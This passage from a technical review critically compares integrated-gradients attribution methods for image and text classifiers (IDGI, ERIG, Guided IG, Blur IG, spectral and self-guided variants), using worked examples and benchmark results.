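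The 2026 results from Myana and colleagues are also mixed. They seem to have tested SmoothGrad on its own, averaging the gradients at 50 noisy copies of the image without any path. It had the lowest insertion score of six methods on all six ImageNet networks. On ResNet101, for example, it scored 0.183, compared with 0.395 for integrated gradients. But its maps overlapped the objects better than those of integrated gradients on all six networks. On ResNet101, its intersection over union (the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover) was 0.129, compared with 0.078 for integrated gradients.

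The low insertion scores may have little to do with smoothing. SmoothGrad without a path averages plain gradients, and in 2023 *IDGI* reported that the plain gradient had the lowest insertion score on all eleven networks tested. The overlap could still improve if averaging spreads credit more evenly over the object but ranks individual pixels less accurately.

Myana and colleagues also combined SmoothGrad with integrated gradients on a fixed budget of 200 gradients, with 20 steps for each of 10 noisy copies. Small random changes to the photograph then altered the map less in absolute terms on all six networks, by factors of 1.6 to 3.5. Relative to the size of the map, stability improved on three networks and worsened on three. On ResNet101, the relative measure worsened from 30 to 141. Numerical error may explain some of the worsening, because 20 steps can leave a large completeness gap.

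### Dividing each step's change in output

Between two neighbouring intermediate images, the output changes by some amount δF. If feature i has gradient gᵢ and moves by dᵢ, integrated gradients gives it credit of gᵢdᵢ. For small steps these credits sum to δF, so the feature's share of the change is gᵢdᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼdⱼ. IDGI and ERIG keep δF but replace the shares:

IDGI: gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²

ERIG: exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

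The temperature τ is a positive number that the user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the credit on the features with the largest gradients, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

Suppose three features have gradients 0, 1 and 2 at some step and all move by the same amount. At τ = 3, the exponentials in ERIG's formula are 1, 1.40 and 3.79, which sum to 6.19. The shares are:

| Method | Gradient 0 | Gradient 1 | Gradient 2 |
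|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| IDGI | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| ERIG, τ = 3 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

For the linear model F = x₂ + 2x₃, the gradient is (0, 1, 2) everywhere, so these shares hold for the whole path. The output rises by 3 from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Integrated gradients gives attributions of 0, 1 and 2, which match the coefficients. IDGI gives 0, 0.6 and 2.4, and ERIG gives 0.48, 0.68 and 1.84. *IDGI* acknowledges that its method lacks linearity but argues that people usually want to explain complex nonlinear networks. That is true, but a linear model is one of the few cases where the correct attributions are hardly in dispute.

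Both methods satisfy completeness by construction. The shares at each step sum to 1, so the credits sum to that step's change in output, δF, and the changes over all the steps add up to F(x) − F(x′). Completeness holds for any shares that sum to 1, including equal shares for every pixel. It also holds for any number of steps, even one, so checking it cannot show whether a user has taken enough steps.

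### What IDGI removes

*IDGI* derives its formula by splitting the displacement d at each step into a part along the gradient and a remainder at right angles to it. It calls the remainder the noise direction and drops it, because moving along it leaves the output unchanged, to a first approximation. Multiplying the other part by the gradient, feature by feature, gives the squared gradients in the formula.

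This removes correct credit in the earlier linear example, F = 3x₁ − 2x₂, for which integrated gradients correctly gives 3 and −2. The displacement (1, 1) splits into (0.23, −0.15) along the gradient and (0.77, 1.15) at right angles to it. The first part contributes 0.69 and 0.31 to the two attributions, and the remainder contributes 2.31 and −2.31. Dropping the remainder, whose contributions sum to zero, leaves 0.69 and 0.31, so x₂ gets a positive attribution even though it lowers the output.

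In IDGI and ERIG, the sign of every credit comes from δF, which is the same for all features. If the output rises along the whole path, no feature can have a negative attribution, so neither method could show the contrast in sign that Sundararajan and colleagues found between the edges and interiors of retinal lesions.

The new shares also ignore how far each feature moves. For F = x₁ + x₂, with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), only x₁ changes, so integrated gradients gives it the whole increase of 1. IDGI and ERIG give each feature 0.5 because the two gradients are equal. One advantage is that a black pixel in a photograph can get credit even with a black baseline, but the credit no longer measures what changing that pixel did to the output.

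Squaring also makes the map look cleaner by increasing contrast. A pixel with a tenth of the largest gradient gets a hundredth of the credit instead of a tenth. This suppresses noise made up of many small gradients but amplifies isolated large ones.

*IDGI* tested the method on 33,000 to 39,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, using 200 steps and a black baseline. On the straight-line path, it raised the insertion score by 0.08 to 0.15 on all eleven networks. The AUC for agreement with human markings rose from 0.65–0.71 to 0.76–0.83. IDGI also improved both scores on two other kinds of path, which suggests the benefit does not depend on the straight line.

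Myana and colleagues found much weaker agreement with objects. IDGI had the lowest intersection over union of the six methods on every ImageNet network, at 0.007 to 0.031. The choice of measure could explain the difference. AUC depends only on how the pixels rank, whereas Myana and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the overlap over fixed thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. They observe that IDGI concentrates its credit in a few isolated, extremely large values. After rescaling, nearly all the other pixels fall below every threshold, even if they are ranked well.

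### ERIG and features with zero gradient

Myana and colleagues derive ERIG's shares wᵢ by maximizing their entropy, −Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ² ≥ γ, where γ is a minimum average sensitivity. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. They measure sensitivity by the squared gradient because, when a little random noise is added to one feature, the variance of the output is proportional to gᵢ². At the solution, ln wᵢ equals a constant plus gᵢ²/τ, which gives the exponential formula. In principle, γ would fix a different temperature τ at every step, but they use one temperature throughout, and τ = 3 worked well on several networks.

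An exponential is never zero, so ERIG gives every feature a share of every change, including features that the network does not use. It therefore violates the requirement that unused features get zero attribution, which both integrated gradients and IDGI satisfy.

The effect can be large in an image with many pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If all but one had zero gradient at some step, the remaining value would need a gradient of about 6 to get half the credit at τ = 3. With a gradient of 1, it would get only 1.4 times as much credit as each of the others.

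Myana and colleagues do not address zero gradients, even in their appendix on the signs of the weights. That appendix tests a variant that multiplies each share by the sign of the gradient. If the sign of zero is taken as zero, the variant would fix the problem, but the shares in the three-feature example would then be 0, 0.23 and 0.61, which sum to 0.84 and so violate completeness. The variant increased intersection over union on all six networks, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, but lowered the insertion score by 0.04 to 0.30 and made the maps less stable.

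Their closest evidence on unused features comes from FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds assembled from labelled parts. One of its tests checks whether an attribution method marks parts whose removal barely changes the output. ERIG scored 0.87, 0.98 and 0.92 on three networks, slightly above integrated gradients at 0.81, 0.97 and 0.90. But the test counts a part as marked only if its share of the total attribution exceeds a threshold. If a method spreads attribution thinly over the whole image, a small, irrelevant part can stay below that threshold, so the test may not detect the attribution it wrongly receives.

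### Stability of a nearly uniform map

The main claim for ERIG is that its maps are more stable and less noisy. Myana and colleagues support it with a theorem about a small change η in the photograph. They divide the resulting change in the map into two parts. One comes from changes in δF, and the other from changes in the shares. They prove that the second part is at most

L² · M · ‖x − x′‖ · ‖η‖ / (2τ)

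to a first approximation, where L limits how fast the output can change and M limits how fast the gradient can change. Their bound on the first part does not depend on τ. Raising the temperature therefore limits how much an erratic gradient can affect the map.

As the temperature τ grows, the shares become more equal. Each approaches 1/n, where n is the number of features, and the map becomes uniform. The bound approaches zero because the shares depend less and less on the gradients. The theorem can't be used to choose a good temperature, as Myana and colleagues acknowledge, so they chose one by experiment.

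In their test with small random changes to photographs, ERIG did better than integrated gradients on every network. The size of the advantage depends greatly on the measure:

| Network | Absolute: integrated gradients | Absolute: ERIG | Relative: integrated gradients | Relative: ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.000086 | 30.3 | 1.07 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 0.000067 | 18.8 | 1.27 |
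| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.00010 | 23.1 | 2.20 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.00030 | 20.6 | 4.95 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.000067 | 134.2 | 1.60 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.000039 | 42.1 | 0.76 |

On ResNet101, ERIG's absolute figure is about 8,000 times lower, but its relative figure is only 28 times lower. This implies that its attribution maps are roughly 280 times smaller, measured by the square root of the sum of squared attributions, so most of the absolute advantage comes from the size of the maps. The relative advantage is still substantial, but not universal. On photographs of pets with a ViT-B network, ERIG scored 26.0, which is worse than the 10.2 for integrated gradients.

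Dividing by the size of the map does not rule out a trivial explanation either. A uniform map changes only when F(x) − F(x′) changes, so it can be very stable in relative terms yet contain no information about which pixels matter. The same applies to tests with changes designed to alter the map, because a nearly uniform map has very little pattern for an attacker to rearrange. On ResNet101, such changes raised the relative figure for integrated gradients to 117 but left ERIG's at 1.03.

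The noise results suggest that ERIG's maps are close to uniform. Myana and colleagues estimate noise with a filter that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, and report −log₁₀ of the estimated variance, so higher scores mean less noise. On ResNet101, ERIG scored 16.8 and integrated gradients scored 6.6, which correspond to standard deviations of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

We can compare these figures with the average attribution, which completeness fixes. If the output changes by 0.5 and the image has 224 × 224 pixels, the average is 1 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel, about 2,500 times ERIG's noise estimate. In an otherwise flat map, a single pixel that exceeded its neighbours by a tenth of the average would be enough to produce that estimate. Some maps may vary more, because the filter ignores gradual changes across the image and the score is an average over photographs. But the fine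 detail in a typical ERIG map seems to be tiny differences on top of a nearly constant value.

Those differences can still rank pixels usefully. When every squared gradient is far below τ, ERIG's shares are approximately

(1/n) · [1 + (gᵢ² − average of g²)/τ]

At each step, the pixels are then in the same order as under IDGI, apart from the uniform background. This helps explain why ERIG and IDGI score similarly on fidelity tests that use only the ranking. Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 can also hide the background and stretch small differences to fill the whole range, so an ERIG map can look sharply focused even though its attributions are almost equal.

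The noise score also depends on scale. Dividing every attribution by 10 raises it by 2 without changing how the map looks. Across six methods and six networks, the score's rank correlation was 0.91 to 0.93 with the absolute stability measures, but only 0.52 to 0.55 with the relative measure. Without ERIG, the correlation with the relative measure fell to between 0.17 and 0.23. Myana and colleagues also found that the score kept rising with the temperature, whereas fidelity and overlap with objects peaked at intermediate temperatures. A uniform map gets the best possible noise score, so a high score alone is weak evidence of a good explanation. They also warn that low noise and high stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

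Reweighting takes little compute compared with SmoothGrad. On ResNet101, ERIG took 25% longer per step than integrated gradients, and IDGI took 19% longer. Both need only one pass along the path.

### Giving more weight to the end of the path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (April 2026) changes how much each step counts. Like expected gradients, it averages the attributions from many baselines, but it draws them from the straight line itself instead of from a dataset. Choose a random number s between 0 and 1 and start at x′ + s(x − x′). The straight line from there to x is simply the last part of the original path, so integrated gradients gives

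(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ₛ¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα

The gradient at α contributes only when s is below α. Averaging over s therefore multiplies that gradient by G(α), the probability that s is below α:

PSIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ G(α) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα

If all values of s are equally likely, G(α) = α, so the weight rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. Since the formula is a single weighted integral, a program can compute it without drawing random baselines, using no more gradients than integrated gradients does.

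The paper claims that this reduces the variance caused by gradient noise to a third. If the noise at different points is uncorrelated, the variance of a weighted integral is proportional to the integral of the squared weight. This integral is 1 for integrated gradients and ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3 for the new method, so the algebra is correct.

But the weighting also shrinks the signal. If the true gradient is constant, the attribution is multiplied by ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attribution. Halving the ordinary attributions would give the same average and cut the variance to a quarter. If the noise were perfectly correlated along the path, it would also halve, and the relative noise would stay the same.

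In the paper's experiment on the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with added random noise, the variance fell from 0.0099 to 0.0033, almost exactly as predicted. But if each feature moves from 0 to 1, its expected attribution also falls from 1 to 0.5, so the standard deviation rises from 10% of the attribution to 11.5%. The paper reports only the variances, which makes the method look more stable than it is.

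A constant gradient is a special case, and the method could reduce relative noise if the informative gradients came late in the path. Evidence from image classifiers mostly suggests that they come early. In the photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues plotted, the output hardly changed after α = 0.3. The path beyond that point has 70% of the weight under integrated gradients and 91% under uniform path sampling. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* argues that its weighting filters out noise near the baseline, but this weighting would also suppress the steep early rise and preserve most of the noise from the saturated segment.

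The total attribution can change just as much. Path-sampled attributions sum to the output at the photograph minus the average output along the path. In the earlier example, where the output rises steeply around α = 0.1, that average is 0.90, so the attributions sum to 0.10 instead of 0.99.

Myana and colleagues tested a related idea. Assuming that early gradients are less informative, they lowered ERIG's temperature along the path, so that the shares were almost equal near the baseline and highly concentrated near the photograph. The deletion score, for which lower is better, worsened by 0.20 to 0.35 on all six networks. The temperature range was extreme, from 10¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, so a gentler schedule might have done better. Users who, like Akhtar and Jalwana, want to know only which features matter at the photograph itself might still have reason to favour the last gradients on the path.

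## Choosing a path by rule or by the model's own gradients

IDGI, ERIG and path sampling change the weight of each gradient, but they still compute the gradients at the same intermediate images. If the noise depends on where the straight line goes, a different path might avoid it. Some methods use the network's gradients to guide the path, while others fix it in advance with a rule, such as gradually sharpening a blurred photograph.

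### How Guided IG steers

Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced the idea of an adaptive path in 2021 along with Guided IG, their own version of it. Ideally, they wanted the path that minimises

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · dγᵢ/dα| dα

This is the total credit along the path with all signs made positive. Completeness fixes the signed total at F(x) − F(x′), so the minimum can't be smaller than the absolute value of that difference. Any excess is credit that cancels out, which the objective treats as noise. But some cancellation comes from the model itself. For F = 3x₁ − 2x₂, with every feature moving from 0 to 1, the unsigned total is 5 on every monotone path, although the output changes by only 1.

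Finding the best path would require the gradient at every possible image, so Guided IG makes a greedy choice at each step instead:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Set aside every pixel that has already reached its final value.
3. Select the 10% of the remaining pixels with the smallest absolute gradients.
4. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and credit each with its gradient times the distance it moved.
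5. Repeat until the image matches the photograph.

With T steps, each step covers 1/T of the total distance, measured by adding up the absolute changes of all pixels. If the selected pixels reach their final values before the step has covered its distance, the algorithm selects the next 10% using the same gradient.

The equations in the 2021 paper select the pixels with the smallest partial derivatives, although Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey describes the rule as following the steepest. Pixels with large gradients therefore change later, which helps only if their gradients shrink as the rest of the image appears. Every pixel must change eventually, so a gradient that stays large still contributes to the attribution map.

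Guided IG needs about as many gradients as integrated gradients, but it can't compute them in parallel for a single image. Integrated gradients follows a straight line, so all 200 intermediate images are known in advance and a graphics processor can handle many at once. In Guided IG, each intermediate image depends on the gradient at the previous one. Users can still process several photographs in parallel.

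### Removing noise and reassigning credit

Guided IG can fix the distortion in an earlier example. The model F = u + v + 6u(1 − u)v equals u + v whenever both features are 0 or 1, yet the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives attributions of 0 for u and 2 for v. The two gradients are equal at the start, but after one small step the gradient for u is slightly smaller, so Guided IG moves u all the way to 1 while v stays near 0. The term 6u(1 − u)v, which caused the distortion, is almost zero along this path, and both attributions are about 1.

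The same rule can also reassign a real joint effect. Take F = x + 3xy, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradients are 1 + 3y for x and 3x for y. On the straight line, both features equal α, so the attributions are

for x: ∫₀¹ (1 + 3α) dα = 2.5

for y: ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 1.5

At the baseline, the gradient is 1 for x and 0 for y, so Guided IG moves y first. The gradient for y stays at 0 while x is 0, so y reaches 1 with an attribution of 0. By then the gradient for x has risen to 4, so x receives an attribution of 4 when it moves. Guided IG therefore attributes nothing to y, although setting y to 0 at the input would lower the output from 4 to 1.

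Neither gradient is ever negative here, so the total absolute credit is 4 on every monotone path, including the straight line. All of these paths therefore score equally on the objective, and the extreme split comes from the greedy rule.

The example also shows that Guided IG lacks linearity, which Kapishnikov and colleagues call additivity and left for further study. Applied to x alone, the method gives attributions of 1 and 0. Applied to 3xy alone, it gives 1.5 each, because the two gradients are equal and the features move together. Linearity would therefore require attributions of 2.5 and 1.5 for x + 3xy, but Guided IG gives 4 and 0. Lundstrom and colleagues define a path method as one whose path depends only on the input and the baseline, so their uniqueness results do not cover adaptive paths.

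### The dispute over symmetry

Researchers disagree about whether Guided IG preserves symmetry. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it does. If swapping two features never changes F, their gradients are equal whenever their values are equal, and Guided IG then selects both or neither. If the two features also have the same starting value and the same final value, they stay equal along the whole path and get equal attributions. *IG2* restates this condition and also relies on it. But Sarpong and Commey write that Guided IG loses symmetry because a path that depends on the gradients no longer treats the features interchangeably.

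The proof seems right and the objection mistaken. Relabelling the features relabels their gradients in the same way, so the path changes only in its labels. The proof also doesn't contradict the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that only the straight line preserves symmetry. Their argument fixes a path first and then, if the path isn't straight, builds a function for which it violates symmetry, but an adaptive path would change with the new function.

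The guarantee is fragile, though. For F = xy from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for x is y and the gradient for y is x. If x and y move exactly together, each gets 0.5. If a rounding error puts x slightly ahead, x has the smaller gradient, so the rule moves it further ahead. x then reaches 1 with almost no credit, and y gets nearly all of it. Code that breaks ties by position in the image would have the same effect. Few pixels in a photograph are interchangeable, but a tiny initial difference can decide how credit is split between any two that interact in this way.

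### Benchmark results and anchors

Kapishnikov and colleagues added anchors to keep the path from straying too far from the straight line. They divide the line into K + 1 equal segments and run Guided IG on each one, so the path returns to the line at K points. With 20 anchors, no pixel can be ahead of another by more than 1/21 of the way from baseline to input.

Anchors keep the path near the straight line, which brings the attributions closer to those of the straight line. For F = x + 3xy, the attribution of y is 0 with no anchors, 0.75 with one and 1.43 with 20. On the straight line it is 1.5, which is y's share of the joint effect 3xy.

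The main benchmark was the test of agreement with regions that people had marked, using a black baseline. It covered about 4,000 ImageNet photographs per network and 5,000 from Open Images, as well as the retinal images. The table gives the AUC values and includes Blur IG, which follows a fixed path from a blurred image to the sharp one:

| Images and network | Integrated gradients | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors | Blur IG |
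|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 | 0.652 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 | 0.662 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.663 |
| Open Images, ResNet | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.619 |
| Retina, Inception | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 | 0.830 |

On ordinary photographs, Guided IG raised the score by 0.04 to 0.08, and adding anchors lowered it slightly. On retinal images, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.643, below the simple edge detector. Ten anchors raised the score to 0.850 and 40 raised it to 0.865, so on these images the path had to stay close to the straight line to score well.

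One possible reason is that the unanchored path passes through images that the retinal network handles badly, which would fit the concern that Guided IG drifts away from realistic images. Another is numerical error, because a Guided IG path through n features can be up to √n times as long as the straight line in Euclidean distance, or up to 388 times for a 224 × 224 colour image, so 200 steps may be too few. Measuring the completeness gap on the unanchored paths would help distinguish between these explanations.

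A second test used the softmax information curve, which reveals the highest-ranked parts of an image first and measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers. The areas under the curve, with black and white baselines, were:

| Images and network | Integrated gradients | Guided IG, no anchors | 20 anchors | 40 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.544 | 0.550 | 0.584 | 0.592 |
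| Open Images, ResNet | 0.694 | 0.634 | 0.701 | 0.734 |

By this measure, anchors helped on ordinary photographs too, and Guided IG without anchors did worse than integrated gradients on Open Images. Keeping the path closer to the straight line improves recovery of the network's confidence but reduces agreement with human markings. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default.

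The gain also depends on the baseline. With two random baselines on Open Images, unanchored Guided IG scored 0.607 for agreement with human markings, compared with 0.600 for integrated gradients. Combining Guided IG with SmoothGrad also added little. On ResNet, SmoothGrad scored 0.781 with the straight-line path, 0.776 with unanchored Guided IG and 0.799 with 20 anchors. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that smoothing and guidance remove much of the same noise. They also cite the closed-path test as evidence, but it relies on a questionable assumption about the correct answer.

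### From blurred to sharp

Blur IG, introduced in 2020, uses a heavily blurred copy of the photograph as its baseline and follows a path that gradually reduces the blur. This path does not depend on the network. The attributions come from the usual path integral.

Unlike brightening a black image, sharpening a blurred one can give credit to black pixels. Suppose a row of three pixels has values 0, 1 and 0, and blurring turns them into ¼, ½ and ¼. As the image sharpens, the middle pixel brightens and its neighbours darken to black. The neighbours can get credit because their values change along the path. As with any blurred baseline, smooth areas get almost no credit.

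Kim and colleagues observed this in 2026, finding that boundary artefacts tended to dominate Blur IG's maps. Sarpong and Commey raise a different objection, that the attributions are no longer additive in the original pixels because the path runs through levels of blur. That seems mistaken, because a blurred image still has ordinary pixel values, and the chain rule gives the pixels shares that add up to the total.

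In the 2021 benchmark, Blur IG improved on integrated gradients by 0.06 on Open Images but made little difference elsewhere. Its intermediate images don't depend on the model's gradients, so a program can process them in parallel. The user has to choose the maximum blur, and the 2021 and 2026 tests both used a standard deviation of 35.

### Dominant components first

Spectral Integrated Gradients, which Kim and colleagues presented in May 2026, also reveals coarse structure before detail. It treats the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a grid of numbers, one grid for each colour channel. Singular value decomposition writes each grid as a sum of simple patterns:

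x − x′ = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each pattern is a column of numbers, uᵢ, multiplied by a row, vᵢ. The singular value σᵢ measures how much the pattern contributes to the difference, and the patterns are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. The first k patterns approximate the grid as closely, in squared error, as any k such patterns can.

The path fades in each pattern over its own interval. Pattern i starts at

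sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and reaches full strength at sᵢ + ω. With the default ω = 0.4, the largest pattern appears between α = 0 and 0.4, one with half its singular value between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. Setting ω to 1 gives the straight line. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, choosing the best approximation to the picture does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

The method satisfies completeness but not the symmetry axiom of 2017. Kim and colleagues prove a different property, that the attribution map rotates or mirrors with the image if rotating or mirroring the image never changes the network's output. In a 2 × 2 example that violates the axiom, the image differs from a black baseline by 1 and 1 in the top row and by 0 and 1 in the bottom row. With the first pattern alone, the differences are 0.72 and 1.17 in the top row and 0.45 and 0.72 in the bottom row.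 The two top pixels therefore have equal values at both ends of the path but not in between. If the output is their product, fully revealing the first pattern before the second gives them attributions of 0.72 and 0.28, although they are interchangeable. The path is also not monotone, because the bottom-left pixel brightens and then returns to black.

Kim and colleagues compared the method with nine others on three datasets and three networks, mostly with 200 steps. It had the highest DiffID in seven of the nine combinations. On ImageNet, the scores were:

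| Network | Integrated gradients | Blur IG | Spectral Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.378 |

They also checked whether the largest attribution fell on the object. It did in 67% of images on average, compared with 65% for Blur IG. In a test on small colour photographs, they removed the highest-ranked half of the pixels and retrained the network. Accuracy dropped to about 30%, lower than with any other method's ranking.

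Much of the advantage over integrated gradients seems to come from the baseline. In a separate test on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, Kim and colleagues changed the baseline but kept each method's rule for the path. The DiffID scores were:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Spectral Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.304 | 0.314 |

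With a blurred baseline, the difference between the methods shrinks from 0.189 to 0.010. The straight line from a blurred photograph scores 0.304, almost as good as Blur IG's 0.312 in the main comparison, although the image samples and the strength of the blur may differ. A user of integrated gradients might therefore get most of the improvement by changing only the baseline.

Kim and colleagues suggest that fine detail appearing early in the path causes the noise, but their comparison with other coarse-to-fine paths only partly supports this. Averaged over all nine combinations, their path scored 0.405, while similar paths built from Laplacian pyramids and wavelets scored 0.351 and 0.335. The straight line scored 0.288, but a path that uses the discrete cosine transform to reveal low spatial frequencies first scored 0.273, so revealing coarse structure first is not enough by itself to improve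 on the straight line.

The score also depends on the overlap setting, ω. On photographs of pets with ResNet18, it fell from 0.518 at ω = 0.5 to 0.363 at ω = 0.6, slightly below the straight line's 0.379. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the path becoming too similar to the straight line, but that doesn't explain why the path scored worse than the straight line.

The method took 1.21 seconds to produce an attribution map on an Nvidia B200 processor, only 16% longer than the 1.05 seconds integrated gradients took. The path depends only on the photograph and the baseline, so a processor can compute the gradients in parallel.

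### Starting from the photograph

A user of any of these methods still has to choose a starting image or a maximum blur. In 2026, Henry, Ruget and colleagues, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, removed this choice by running the path backwards. Their method, SIGMA, starts at the photograph and changes it until the network's confidence in the predicted class falls below 1%. Each step works as follows:

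1. Draw +1 or −1 at random for every pixel, which gives a pattern of static, D.
2. Add a small multiple of the pattern, cD, to the current image and record the confidence f₊. Subtract it instead and record f₋.
3. Move the image by −a · (f₊ − f₋)/(2c) · D, where a is the step size. This adds or subtracts the static, whichever lowers the confidence.
4. Compute the gradient g at the new image and credit pixel i with gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ of the drop in confidence.

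Like IDGI and ERIG, SIGMA satisfies completeness by construction and gives each pixel credit that does not depend on how far the pixel moved. It uses signed gradients instead of squared ones, which keeps negative contributions but makes the formula unstable when the gradients nearly cancel. If two pixels have gradients of 3 and −2.9 and the confidence drops by 0.05, their credits are 1.5 and −1.45. If the second gradient is −3.1, the credits become −1.5 and 1.55, so a small change in one gradient reverses the signs of both credits.

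Without a user-chosen baseline, the end of the path becomes the reference point. It is an adversarial example, an image that people still recognise but the network does not, so the attributions explain the difference between the photograph and this altered copy. The end point also varies from run to run. In one illustration, seven paths from a photograph of a goldfish ended at images that the network labelled as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead. SIGMA also moves by adding random noise, so nothing keeps its path near the training data.

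Henry and colleagues averaged seven random paths for each map and tested 1,000 images per dataset. The areas under the softmax information curve were:

| Images and network | Integrated gradients | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Lung CT scans, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
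| X-rays of baggage, InceptionV3 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The gains are mostly small, and some may come from averaging seven paths, because integrated gradients used only one. SIGMA's agreement with expert markings was mixed. Its largest attribution fell inside the marked region in 58% of the baggage X-rays, compared with 23% for integrated gradients, and in 58% of the lung scans, compared with 94% for integrated gradients.

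Henry and colleagues also use the variation between paths to compute a standard error for each pixel, which shrinks as they average more paths. This error measures the randomness of the algorithm, not whether the map is correct.

The amount of computation SIGMA needs varies with the image, because the number of steps depends on how quickly the confidence falls. Each step needs a gradient and two extra evaluations of the network. A step can't start until the previous one finishes, but the seven paths can run in parallel.

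### Words and embeddings

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients can follow a straight line from a neutral embedding, such as that of a mask symbol, to the embedding of each word in a sentence. A point halfway between the mask and "excellent" generally corresponds to no word, whereas a dimmed photograph still shows something.

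Discretized integrated gradients (2021) chooses intermediate points close to the embeddings of real words. It adjusts them to make every coordinate move steadily towards its final value, so they may not exactly match any word. Even if they did, choosing the series of words for each position separately could produce sentences that nobody would write.

Sequential integrated gradients (2023) moves one word at a time from the mask to its final embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence intact, so the surrounding context is always real. This requires one path per word, so a 20-word sentence with 50 steps per path needs 1,000 gradients instead of 50. The attributions also no longer sum to the total change in the output. Suppose x and y stand for two words in F = x + 3xy, and each moves from 0 to 1. Moving x while y is 1 gives x an attribution of 4, and moving y while x is 1 gives y an attribution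 of 3. These sum to 7, although the output rises by only 4 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because each word gets the whole joint effect, 3xy.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested whether their ordering by singular values also helps with text. They used 500 examples each from SST-2 and IMDb, two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment. The DiffID scores were:

| Model and data | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Spectral, ω = 0.4 | Spectral, ω = 0.9 |
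|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.238 | 0.272 | 0.223 | 0.271 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 0.238 | 0.268 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| BERT-base, IMDb | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.155 | 0.223 |
| BERT-large, IMDb | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.164 |

The method's default setting for images did worse than the straight-line path on three of the four combinations, and the method matched the straight-line path only when ω made the two paths almost the same. The largest patterns in a table of word embeddings do not generally correspond to the broad meaning of a sentence. On BERT-large, multiplying the input by a single gradient did better than either kind of path.

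### Paths through internal activations

Path methods can also divide credit among units inside a network. A straight line between two sets of activations has the same problem as one between word embeddings, because no input may produce the activations in between. Conductance avoids this by moving the input along its usual path and following each internal unit as it responds. If Hⱼ is the activation of unit j and G is the rest of the network, the unit's attribution is

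∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ · dHⱼ/dα dα

This is an ordinary path integral whose path is determined by the network. Every set of activations along the path comes from an actual intermediate image, even if that image is unrealistic. A unit's activation can rise and fall along the path, which Lundstrom and colleagues cite as a reason not to dismiss non-monotone paths.

In 2022, researchers tested conductance by switching off units in ResNet-152, an image classifier. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first destroyed accuracy quickly, while removing the lowest-ranked first generally preserved it better than random removal did. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.

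Lundstrom and colleagues also ranked units by how much they contributed to the attributions in a single region of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they removed the top 1% of units in a convolutional layer for the right-hand light. The attributions moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% for the whole image instead scattered the attributions and lowered the confidence to 0.939. In this one photograph, the regional ranking had found units that mattered for the right-hand light.

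Researchers use a similar calculation to find circuits in language models, which are small sets of components and connections that account for most of a model's behaviour on a task. The direct method runs the model on two prompts that differ in one relevant detail, then swaps the activation on one connection at a time and measures the effect on the output. Large models have too many connections for this, so a common shortcut estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. To allow for saturation, the integrated gradients version averages the gradient over points on a straight line between the embeddings of the two prompts.

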